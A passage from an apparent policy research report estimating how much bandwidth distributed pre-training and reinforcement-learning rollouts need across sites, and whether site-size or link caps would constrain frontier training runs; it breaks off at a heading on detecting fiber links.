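Meta's test with 98,000 H100s involved about as many chips as one capped site, spread over four nearby buildings. Twelve copies of the model averaged their gradients at every step. The steps were so long that, with a three-trillion-parameter model, each building would have sent only about 4 terabits a second. Salpekar and colleagues don't compare the speed with that of a single building, so the test gives no figure for training efficiency, but it does show how a run can survive the loss of a site. The engineers deliberately shut down one copy, and the other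 eleven carried on. Stopping and rejoining delayed the whole run by about three minutes. At this scale something failed every 18 minutes, and Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the method raised productive time from 44% to 80%.

Li and colleagues built a testbed at Meta with clusters of H100s and spools of fiber up to 500 km long. They timed exchanges among 16 GPUs over the full 500 km. The time generally rose in proportion to distance, although the largest exchanges needed manual tuning beyond 100 km. Their training tests used 64 or 128 GPUs, some of them on a separate research cluster, and mainly varied the bandwidth. At the lowest bandwidth, the connection between clusters could carry only a sixteenth of what the chips could send. A dense model then trained 28% faster with data parallelism between the clusters than with pipeline parallelism, whereas a mixture-of-experts model with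 128 experts trained 49% faster with pipeline parallelism.

This is because adding experts enlarges the gradient but not the activations that a pipeline passes along. In the ten-site example, if the model's layers were as wide as those of Llama 3.1 405B, a site in the middle of a pipeline would send about 3.9 terabytes per step, slightly more than the 3.6 terabytes for data parallelism. Pipelining would therefore not reduce the data sent for a dense model, but for the sparse version it would avoid most of the 570 terabits a second.

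Two university groups tested pipelines on a smaller scale. Chen and colleagues slowed the connections inside one supercomputer and trained on 32 GPUs. With enough memory and a larger batch, their schedule hid most of a 76-millisecond delay. Low bandwidth, equivalent to about 105 gigabits a second in a more realistic run, slowed training much more. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, used 64 Huawei Ascend chips at three real sites, with 3.2 terabits a second of bandwidth over 120 km. Compared with a standard pipeline, their schedule cut the share of time that chips sat idle by up to 79% and made steps about 9% faster. They did not compare it with training at one site. Their link also provided a generous 50 gigabits a second per chip, a ratio that would require 5 petabits a second for 100,000 chips.

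### What simulations add

Nobody has published a test that combines 100,000-chip sites with hundreds of kilometers of fiber, so evidence at that scale comes from simulation. Chen and colleagues simulated training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs split between two sites. Varying the delay from 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference, but varying the bandwidth from 32 gigabits to about 8 terabits a second made a large difference. By their formula, averaging the gradients would take more than three minutes at the lowest bandwidth and 0.8 seconds at the highest, compared with about 10 seconds of computation per step. They assumed that data parallelism doesn't overlap communication with computation, which makes it look worse than it would be in practice. This may partly explain why they generally prefer pipelines while Meta uses data parallelism between buildings.

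Li and colleagues simulated a training run on 100,000 GPUs, based on one of Meta's own. With data parallelism between buildings, raising the delay from 0.05 to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 km of fiber, lengthened each step by 7%. When the network also lost 0.02% of data packets, the same change lengthened steps by 30%, because recovering lost data takes longer over a long link. With pipeline parallelism, steps became 93% longer. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as its links inside a building. Li and colleagues suggest sending spare copies of some data, or error-correcting codes, so that the receiver can repair losses without waiting.

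| Source | Evidence | Scale | Condition tested | Training efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Measured | 3,072 GPUs, two sites | About 1,000 km | Over 96% |
| Chen and colleagues | Measured, with artificial delay | 32 GPUs | 76-millisecond delay | About 94% |
| Chen and colleagues | Measured, with artificial bandwidth limit | 32 GPUs | Equivalent to 105 gigabits a second | About 75% |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated | 8,192 GPUs, two sites | Pipeline at 512 gigabits a second | About 77% |
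| Li and colleagues | Simulated | 100,000 GPUs | 1-millisecond delay | About 93%, or 77% with packet loss |
| Epoch AI | Calculated | 3.7 million GPUs, 23 sites | 4,800 km ring | At least 95% |

The figures for Li and colleagues compare a long delay between buildings with a short one, so they leave out any slowdown that the short delay itself causes.

### The capacity at which a site cap stops binding

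A developer needs the least bandwidth to escape the example's cap if it uses two sites. To meet the six-month deadline, the two sites must run at 81% efficiency, which requires about 2.8 terabits a second between them at 60 million tokens per step. At 3.5 terabits a second, they would finish in about 145 days if communication overlapped perfectly with computation. Ten sites would each need 5 to 6 terabits a second to finish in time. To keep nearly all of their capacity and finish in about a month, they would each need 32 to 47 terabits a second with good overlap.

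All of these rates are well below the 136 terabits a second of WhiteFiber's leased link. So if a developer is training a dense model and can lease a few pairs of fiber along each route, a site cap alone would add cost and engineering work but would hardly reduce the training the developer could complete. A mixture-of-experts model would need either a pipeline between sites or links on the scale that Microsoft and Meta are building.

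A bandwidth cap aimed only at training that synchronizes at every step would have to be below about 2.8 terabits per second per site, or below about 1.5 if developers used batches of 110 million tokens. Either limit is still thousands of times the bandwidth a site needs for text inference.

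## How much training is lost when sites synchronize less often

If a developer's links are too slow for sites to synchronize at every step, low-communication training could reduce the bandwidth each site needs from terabits to a few gigabits per second in the ten-site example.

How much training is lost depends on how long the chips still wait for updates and how much less the model learns as the sites' copies drift apart. The waiting is easy to measure, but to measure the lost learning, researchers have to train the same model with frequent and infrequent synchronization and compare the results. This is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models.

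### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most current methods build on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe it as a loop:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, often 30 or 100, without contacting the others.
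3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference has one entry per parameter, so it is as large as a gradient.
4. The sites average their differences.
5. They apply the average to the starting parameters as if it were a gradient. This *outer update* includes momentum, which means that it carries over part of the direction of earlier outer updates.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the result and returns to step 2.

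With M sites, the quantity they compute in step 4 is:

average difference = (1/M) × sum over sites of (starting parameters − parameters after local training)

Momentum produces a much better model than plain averaging does. The best size for the outer update depends on the number of copies and how often they synchronize, but hardly on model size, so a developer can tune it on small models with little compute.

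Synchronizing every 100 steps cuts the total data sent 100-fold. For the ten sites, that reduces the average rate from 32 terabits to about 320 gigabits a second. But basic DiLoCo sends the whole change in weights at once while the chips wait, so it needs a faster link than the average rate implies. Charles and colleagues simulated the link speeds needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. To keep chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed about 324 gigabits a second and DiLoCo with 100 local steps needed about 34, less than a tenfold reduction. To keep them computing 50% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed about 127 gigabits a second and DiLoCo about 2, a reduction of more than 60-fold.

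### Streaming, compression and asynchronous merging

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made two changes to reduce the time sites spend waiting to synchronize. They divided the model into fragments of three layers and synchronized one fragment at a time on a staggered schedule. The total amount of data sent stays the same, but peak traffic for a 24-layer model falls to an eighth. They also let the sites keep training while a fragment was in transit and merge the result a few steps later. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) by less than 0.2%. They recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays bring little further benefit.

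Late merging can also make training unstable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried the five-step delay on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without dividing it into fragments. Training diverged after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with another. The paper suggests that using fragments may keep the method stable.

The third change was compression. Douillard and colleagues sent each entry of the difference as a 4-bit number and saw no loss of quality in models of up to a billion parameters. The savings from compression multiplied in full with those from taking 100 local steps between synchronizations. A billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached the same loss as one trained with data parallelism, while the sites exchanged 400 times less data (11 terabytes instead of 4,418). The method needs about two-thirds more memory if everything stays on the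 accelerators, but most of the extra data can be kept in the servers' ordinary memory.

Researchers disagree about how far compression can go. In Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates raised the loss by only 0.09%, while 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of fiber. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated even 1-bit updates early in training, but a tiny model trained to convergence needed 5 bits. Nobody has measured how many bits a language model needs late in training, when its updates are small and errors probably matter more.

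Reddy also found that compression errors can build up. When every site applied its own distorted copy of the update, the penalty from a 4-bit code grew from 2% after 40 exchanges to 86% after 640. The penalty disappeared when the central server applied the same compressed update as the sites. This fix needs no extra bandwidth, but a developer who overlooked it might not notice the problem in a short test.

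The methods above still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a *learner*, trains continuously and exchanges fragments with a central server. The server merges whatever has arrived and gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner fails, the others keep training, and the failed learner copies the current model from one of them when it returns.

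Merging learners' results too early lowers quality. In one test, eight learners ran on two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest running 18% behind the fastest. Waiting for all eight left the chips doing useful work only 84% of the time. Merging as soon as one learner's results arrived raised this to 100%, but the average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text benchmarks and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image benchmarks. Waiting briefly for other learners after the first results arrived raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 and still kept the chips fully busy.

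### How much learning is lost

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They trained models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, either with ordinary data parallelism or with DiLoCo synchronizing every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss from using DiLoCo, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

| Copies of the model | 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
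|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | Not tested |

These small differences in loss matter because reducing loss takes a lot of computation. In the data-parallel runs, loss was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 0.095, and computation grew with the square of model size. Making up for a 1% higher loss would therefore take about 23% more computation.

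DiLoCo with one copy of the model beat ordinary training at every size, apparently because the outer update helps even when there is nothing to average. A developer with a single site could also use DiLoCo this way, so the loss from splitting a run should be measured against DiLoCo with one copy. Compared with that baseline, two copies of the 10-billion-parameter model lost no training efficiency, and four kept about 90% of it. Eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model kept about 74%.

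It is less clear whether the penalty disappears in larger models. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of copies, and those curves imply that four copies should overtake data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters and eight at about 10 billion. But when they trained four copies at 4 and 10 billion parameters, the loss was still 0.2% and 0.3% higher than with data parallelism, about the same gap as at 2.4 billion. They also fitted a single formula to all their results, in which the penalty depends on the number of copies and not on the size of the model. Under that formula, each doubling of the copies requires about 18% more computation, so ten copies would need 1.72 times as much as one, a training efficiency of 58%.

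The formula is probably too pessimistic for large models. It predicts that loss will be 2.4% higher with eight copies than with one, but the actual difference at 2.4 billion parameters was only 1.5%. For the trillion-parameter model in the example, 58% is a cautious estimate and 100% is an optimistic one.

Google's newer results support the more optimistic estimates. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight learners. The model scored 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism. At 9 billion parameters, the text score was 0.2 points higher than with data parallelism and the image score 0.9 points lower. Mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters did about as well with either method. However, benchmark averages are noisier than loss, so they might not show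 a difference equivalent to 10% or 20% of the computation.

Longer training seems to help. The team's 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on text than its data-parallel counterpart after 26 billion tokens, but slightly better, 64.9 to 64.5, after 1.3 trillion. The run in the example uses about 170 tokens per parameter, well above the 20 that Charles and colleagues used in their main comparison, so it should benefit.

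### Runs over slow links

The largest run of this kind is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 groups, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, contributed to each exchange (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each group trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 entries in its difference, at 2 bits each. It kept a running total of what it left out and added that to the next update, so most of the omitted information was eventually sent. This may be why 2-bit numbers worked here but failed in Google's test, for which the team did not describe such a correction.

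Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. The earlier INTELLECT-1 run managed about 82% with a model a seventh of the size. The 70-second figure is hard to reconcile with Covenant's stated limits of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At the stated compression, each update would be about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. Either the groups must have had faster connections than the limits suggest, or the exchanges took longer than reported. Covenant-72B is therefore better evidence that heavy compression works on a large model than that 500 megabits a second is enough.

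The model's quality is harder to judge, because nobody trained a matching model at one site. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 to LLaMA's 84.3. Because the models used different training data, a substantial loss of efficiency might not show up in these scores.

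Google's test over real distances used a smaller model and a better-documented network. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States with 2 to 5 gigabits a second between them. The eight learners ran at about the same speed as they did in one data center, because each exchange took no longer than a training step. Data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower. The paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", since a developer planning a synchronous run would have arranged more bandwidth. The comparison with one data center is more useful for judging a link cap, although it covers only speed and not how well the model learned.

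In November 2026, Core Automation ran low-communication training over a much longer distance, between clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart on a 25-gigabit link. Light needs at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber. That delay would seriously slow a synchronous run with one-second steps, but it is trivial if the clusters train separately for minutes at a time. The link's bandwidth equals but does not exceed the threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so an inspector would have had to rely on the treaty's condition about chips working together.

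| Case | Data rate per site | Scale | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, synchronizing every step | Undisclosed | 340 billion parameters, 2 sites | Over 96% of single-site speed | Measured |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter run | 2–5 gigabits a second | 8 learners in 4 regions | About the same speed as in one data center | Measured |
| Covenant-72B | 110 megabits up, 500 down (stated limits) | 72 billion parameters, up to 20 groups | Computing 94.5% of the time | Measured, but the limits are doubtful |
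| Charles and colleagues, 100 local steps | 34 gigabits a second | 405 billion parameters | Computing 95% of the time | Simulated |
| Charles and colleagues, 100 local steps | 2 gigabits a second | 405 billion parameters | Computing 50% of the time | Simulated |
| Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 4-bit updates | 0.84 gigabits a second | 5 billion parameters, 8 data centers | Computing 95% of the time | Simulated |
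| Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 4-bit updates | 0.26 gigabits a second | 5 billion parameters, 8 data centers | Computing 50% of the time | Simulated |

None of these results includes lost learning.

### Hardware failures

Low-communication training can make a run less vulnerable to chip failures, although splitting a run across sites is often said to make it more fragile. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Ordinary data parallelism did useful work 27% of the time, compared with 58% for a version that could drop the failed chips and continue, and 88% for eight separate learners. The team then trained real models while removing chips in the simulated pattern, and the models' benchmark scores hardly changed.

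Google's assumed failure rate is high. In Meta's test with 98,000 H100s, a failure occurred every 18 minutes, or about once per chip every three years. At Google's rate with 150,000 chips, eight learners had a smaller advantage, 98% to 88%. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

A developer with all its chips on one campus could also divide them into eight learners, so this isn't an advantage of having several sites. Reddy's small simulated model also got only slightly worse when each site missed 2% of the exchanges, though missing 10% raised its loss by about 2%.

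### The ten sites at different data rates

In the example, 100 local steps take about 91 seconds. Sending 16-bit updates then requires about 320 gigabits a second out of each site, and 4-bit updates require about 80. If the developer could compress the 16-bit updates 100-fold without losing anything, about 3 gigabits a second would be enough, one ten-thousandth of what synchronous training requires.

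The figures in the table account for both waiting time and lost learning. The lower figure in each range assumes that ten copies learn 58% as efficiently as one, and the higher figure assumes no loss of efficiency. All the figures are extrapolated from much smaller models and assume that communication overlaps perfectly with computation.

| Data rate out of each site | 16-bit updates | 4-bit updates | 100-fold compression |
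|---|---|---|---|
| 320 gigabits a second | 58–100% | 58–100% | 58–100% |
| 80 gigabits a second | 15–25% | 58–100% | 58–100% |
| 25 gigabits a second | 5–8% | 18–32% | 58–100% |
| 3.2 gigabits a second | About 1% | 2–4% | 58–100% |
| 780 megabits a second | Under 1% | 1% or less | 14–25% |

With enough bandwidth, the ten sites would finish the run in 29 to 50 days. If bandwidth is lower than a method needs, efficiency falls in proportion. A developer would respond by changing the method, so the efficiency at a given data rate depends mostly on which column is realistic.

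The 4-bit column has the best support, since Douillard and colleagues tested that combination against ordinary training and found no loss. The last column goes beyond any published run. Covenant-72B's compression is 146-fold compared with 32-bit numbers, or 73-fold compared with the 16-bit gradients in the example, and its groups synchronized every 30 steps. The 73-fold compression and less frequent synchronization together cut outgoing data about 2,200-fold.

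Compression shrinks incoming data much less than outgoing data. Each Covenant group picks its own largest entries, so combining the updates would produce a larger one, and every group downloads all the others' updates separately. If the ten sites used this compression with 100 local steps, each would send about 2.4 gigabits a second but receive about 22. A link cap that covered traffic in both directions would therefore restrict this method more than a cap on outgoing traffic alone, but the sites could still run at full speed under a cap of 25 gigabits a second.

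The bottom row is less favorable than the earlier estimate, in which a cap of 780 megabits a second left the ten sites 74% efficient. In that estimate, each site processed 10 million tokens per step instead of 6 million, so the sites exchanged updates less often. Each site also sent its update once instead of passing pieces around a ring, a method that requires sending 1.8 times as much data. A developer could make both changes. Larger batches are plausible because Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grew with the number of copies and would be about twice as large for ten copies as for one.

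A mixture-of-experts model would need more bandwidth here too. If it had 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, the ten sites would need about 57 gigabits a second even after a 10,000-fold saving.

### More sites and smaller sites

The number of learners, each training its own copy of the model, affects learning more than it affects bandwidth. When learners train apart, the changes they make to the model point in almost unrelated directions, so averaging them produces a much shorter step than any one learner took. With ten learners, the average is about a third as long. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, the correction raised the image score from 28.2 to 33.6. That was still below the 36.8 achieved with two learners, though the text score nearly matched the two-learner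 result.

Lowering the site cap would therefore reduce the developer's efficiency somewhat, even if every site had a fast enough link for low-communication training. For a hundred sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the single formula from Charles and colleagues gives an efficiency of about 34%, compared with 58% for ten sites, and the run would take about 86 days. This is a very long extrapolation, because they tested no more than eight copies and even Covenant-72B merged no more than 20. But a cap of 10,000 would stop a developer from finishing in six months only if the efficiency loss were far larger than the formula predicts.

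Ten large sites should avoid most of the losses that Rahman's simulations predict for many small groups, because they have far fewer copies of the model to merge. They also need far less bandwidth per chip than the groups that trained Covenant-72B, each of which sent a full update for as few as eight GPUs.

But large sites need updates more often. A Covenant group took about 40 seconds for each step, while the ten sites in the example would take less than one second. Their model is also 14 times larger. So a link that was fast enough for one of Covenant's groups would be much too slow for a large campus.

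### The gap between the tests and frontier runs

The controlled comparisons used even less computation than Covenant-72B, which used about 1/2,000 as much as the example. Training Google's 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/33,000 of the example's total. The 10-billion-parameter runs by Charles and colleagues used less than half as many operations as Google's model.

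Extrapolating this far could overstate or understate the loss. The penalty shrank as models grew from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and longer training appeared to help, which suggests that a frontier run might lose very little. But problems can appear late in a long run. Covenant-72B's progress began to stall after about 110,000 steps and resumed only after its developers made the outer updates smaller. A company risking billions of dollars' worth of computing time would want to test for such problems first, and each large test would use some of the capacity it was trying to save.

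Developers also train models further after pre-training, which could expose a hidden weakness. Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained with their version of DiLoCo was worse than a conventional one and stayed worse after further training. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team did not see this in its 5-billion-parameter models. After further training, they scored lower than the data-parallel model on a hard knowledge test (18.6 to 21.4) but higher on school mathematics (35.4 to 23.8). The team thinks the flaw in Acker and colleagues' model came from pre-training itself.

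Even a large unexpected loss of training efficiency might not make a link cap effective, because the ten sites finish within six months at any efficiency above about 16%. If developers could use only 4-bit updates every 100 steps, a cap would have to be below roughly 13 to 22 gigabits a second to stop them. With 100-fold compression in both directions, it would have to be below about 0.5 to 0.9 gigabits a second. Charles and colleagues also tested synchronizing every 300 steps, and found that the penalty for waiting longer was smaller in larger models. Waiting that long would cut all these rates to a third. The lowest would then be about 170 megabits a second, less than a third of what a site of 100,000 H100s needs to serve uncompressed text with all its chips.

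## Reinforcement learning spread across sites

A link cap works by slowing the exchange of gradients, or of changes to each site's copy of the model. In reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, most sites may not need to send either. The model learns from scored attempts, called *rollouts*, and generating them is ordinary inference. A developer can therefore compute all the gradients at one site and generate rollouts at the others.

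*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) divides each step into rollout, scoring and training. The chips that train the model receive the generated text with its scores. After training, they send the new weights (the model's parameters) to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next step begins.

Rollouts take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. They can account for more than 90% of it, according to Ye and colleagues. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in which rollouts took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of a step that lasted almost four hours.

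Generating rollouts takes a smaller share of the operations than training on them, since the backward pass takes twice as many operations as generating the same text. But reading the model from memory slows generation down, as Epoch AI explains, so it uses more chip-hours. Developers also throw some rollouts away. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with rollouts from many contributors, and discarded groups of attempts that gave the model nothing to learn from. The rollout machines used four times as much computing power as the training machines.

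### The traffic for a trillion-parameter model

At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills 1 terabyte, or 8 terabits. Developers typically send out new weights every few minutes to every few tens of minutes, according to Ye and colleagues. At one update every 10 minutes, each rollout site must receive:

8 terabits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 13 gigabits a second

That assumes the transfer can take the full 10 minutes. If the chips had to stop generating until the new weights arrived, limiting the lost time to 5% would require a 30-second transfer at 267 gigabits a second.

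Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids the pause, because the chips keep generating with the old weights while the new ones arrive. Epoch AI reports that the weights are often two to five steps out of date. If a lag of four steps is acceptable, the developer can send every other version and take two steps to send it, which halves the data rate to 6.7 gigabits a second.

Each site needs only one copy of the updated model from outside, as when it loads a new model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that Moonshot's software updates Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds.

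The developer can save far more by sending only the weights that have changed. Rollout chips often store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a weight must change by roughly 1/256 of its value before the stored number changes. Reinforcement learning makes such small adjustments that about 99% of the stored numbers stay the same from one step to the next. The training site keeps a more precise copy, in which the small adjustments add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit number. Sending only the changes doesn't reduce accuracy, because the rollout site ends up with exactly the same weights as it would after a full transfer.

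Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has used this method on a commercial model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the changes to a model with 1.04 trillion parameters compressed to "a handful of gigabytes" per step. Sending 5 gigabytes every 10 minutes takes 67 megabits a second. Most published measurements of how many weights change are for 16-bit weights. Miahi and Belilovsky expect even fewer changes to show up in coarser 8-bit weights, but Jiang and colleagues leave 8-bit rollouts to future work.

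Sending the text back to the training site takes little bandwidth. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization can train a dense trillion-parameter model on at most 6.6 million tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 112 megabits a second.

| What crosses the link | Assumptions | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Ten sites, every step | 32 terabits a second |
| Low-communication updates | 100 local steps, 16-bit | 320 gigabits a second |
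| Full weights | Rollouts stop for 30 seconds in every 10 minutes | 267 gigabits a second |
| Full weights | Rollouts continue, new version every 10 minutes | 13 gigabits a second |
| Full weights | Rollouts continue, every other version skipped | 6.7 gigabits a second |
| Changed weights only | 5 gigabytes every 10 minutes | 67 megabits a second |
| Rollout text | All the text one training site can use | 112 megabits a second |

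Even full weights need only about 1/2,400 of the bandwidth that gradients need, and they fit under the draft treaty's threshold of 25 gigabits a second. Changed weights would fit under a cap of 780 megabits a second even if the training site sent them separately to all nine other sites, which would take about 600 megabits a second in total. Under a cap of 31 megabits a second, roughly what a site needs to serve heavily compressed text, a 5-gigabyte update would take 22 minutes, which is still within the usual range.

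Adding chips shortens a gradient step but doesn't make a single rollout much faster, because the model writes one token after another. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a rollout of 200,000 tokens takes 33 minutes. As tasks get longer, developers may update the weights less often, which would reduce the bandwidth they need.

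Some methods require sending more data. Mixture-of-experts models can behave slightly differently on rollout chips and training chips, so Cursor's rollout chips also send a list of which experts handled each token in every mixture-of-experts layer. With 60 such layers and eight experts chosen in each, the list has 480 entries per token, far more data than the token itself. A link cap that covered traffic in both directions might restrict this method, unless the developer compressed the lists or did without them.

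Old weights can also be a problem. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that many training methods need text from the current version of the model and tolerate little delay. One is distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher's predictions on text the model itself has written. Cursor used a form of it for Composer 2.5. If new weights had to arrive within 30 seconds, a 5-gigabyte update would need 1.3 gigabits a second, which is more than the cap of 780 megabits a second but very little bandwidth for a large site.

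### Tests and production runs

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses TensorHub to move weights in its own training. Ye and colleagues tested it between two data centers. In one, 16 GPUs trained a 9-billion-parameter model, while 8 GPUs in the other generated rollouts. Each machine had a 200-gigabit connection to the other data center. The rollout GPUs worked in pairs, and each pair held a full copy of the model.

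With the older method, all four pairs fetched the weights over the long link at once, and every rollout GPU waited 7.8 seconds in a step that took 68 seconds. TensorHub sent one copy over the long link to the first pair, and the other pairs copied the weights from it over the local network. The first pair waited 2.5 seconds and the others 0.45 seconds, which cut the step to 60 seconds. In another version, the weights arrived in the machine's ordinary memory while the GPUs kept generating, and the first pair's wait fell to 0.21 seconds.

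The connection was fast for so few GPUs, and Ye and colleagues don't give the distance or compare the result with training in one data center. But copying 20 gigabytes of weights every 60 seconds takes an average of only 2.7 gigabits a second, so a much slower link could have carried them in the background.

*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested slower links of 1 to 10 gigabits a second, training models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with rollouts in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Sending only the changes to the weights cut the data 79-fold for an 8-billion-parameter model. The rollouts used weights one step old, and training ran within 9% of the speed of an ideal setup in a single data center.

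Jiang and colleagues tested transfers between 32 training GPUs in one Amazon cloud region and 64 rollout GPUs in another. They used a trillion-parameter model, the size of the one in the example, built only for this test. Sending a full copy took 87.5 minutes. Sending only the changes took 150 to 300 seconds, even though they assumed that 3% or 5% of the weights changed, which is more than they measured in real training. If a step took as long as Kimi K2's, stopping all rollouts for 300 seconds would use only about 2% of the step.

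Composer 2 is the strongest evidence, because Cursor trained it this way for commercial use. The run used GPUs in three regions, with rollouts in the United States and Europe. After each training step, the training cluster uploaded the changes to the model's weights to ordinary cloud storage, and each rollout cluster downloaded them. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the rollout clusters needed no direct connection to the training cluster, so a law that capped only dedicated links between sites would not have covered this traffic. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the rollouts, so a regulator looking only at Cursor's own chips would have missed much of the computation.

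### How much of training is reinforcement learning

The leading labs don't appear to have published how much of their largest models' training goes to reinforcement learning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described their spending on it as generally small, especially next to pre-training. Months later, SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* described the labs as "laser focused" on scaling it up. It reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from training done after pre-training.

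The highest published figure is for Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that 85% of the compute budget went to Cursor's own reinforcement learning and other post-training. The rest presumably went to pre-training Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor started from. A company that builds on someone else's model may well put a larger share of its effort into later training than a lab that starts from scratch.

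*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the best share of computation to devote to reinforcement learning, not the share developers actually use. The best share rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. If the trend continued to frontier models, the share would be much higher, but that is an extrapolation of more than a thousandfold.

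Reinforcement learning's share of computation also understates its share of chip time. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% during pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning that made up 28% of the operations would take about 44% of the chip time.

### What a link cap would still restrict

Scher and Thiergart warned about the shift toward rollouts in 2024, because a link cap may barely slow training if most of the computation goes into generating data. They thought regulators would then have to redesign the limits, and that some changes in training could make the limits useless. They also suggested that international agreements might eventually need to cover inference or post-training directly.

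Even their strict limit of 1 megabit a second for each group of 128 chips could fail. A 5-gigabyte update would take 11 hours to arrive. That delay would be unworkable with 10-minute steps, but it is only about three steps if each is as long as Kimi K2's.

The main reply is that pre-training still requires chips to exchange large amounts of data, and developers are still doing it. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its earlier problems with pre-training and can scale it up again.

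The ten-site example shows how much this reply depends on the share of chip time spent on rollouts. Suppose a link cap stops all exchange of gradients and low-communication updates, so that one site must do everything except generate rollouts. That site would need 290 days to do the whole run alone. With the other nine sites generating the rollouts while it works, it would finish within six months if rollouts make up more than about 37% of the total chip time.

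The evidence falls on both sides of that line. If reinforcement learning takes 44% of the chip time and rollouts take 70–90% of that share, rollouts make up 31–39% of the total, and the run takes about 177 to 200 days. If reinforcement learning takes 85%, as with Composer 2.5, rollouts would make up roughly 60–77% of the total, and the run would take 70 to 120 days. A link cap that worked perfectly against pre-training could therefore fail to constrain a developer who trained the way Cursor does.

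Rules on total computation can cover rollouts wherever the developer generates them. A limit on the number of chips a developer may use covers them automatically if it counts rented chips. A limit on training operations has to include rollouts explicitly, even those the developer discards. Otherwise, training a model like INTELLECT-2 would appear to have taken far less computation than it did. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than to write, because generating rollouts uses the same chips and software as answering customers, so a developer could report it as ordinary business.

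## Finding and measuring high-capacity fiber between sites

A regulator can enforce a link cap only if it can detect violations, which is harder when the cap is low. In the ten-site example, a cap of a few terabits a second would obstruct training that synchronizes at every step, but a cap aimed at low-communication training might have to be a few hundred megabits a second. A link of many terabits leaves physical traces along its route, but one of a few gigabits looks like an ordinary business connection, so someone has to measure it at the site.

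### From one building to the next

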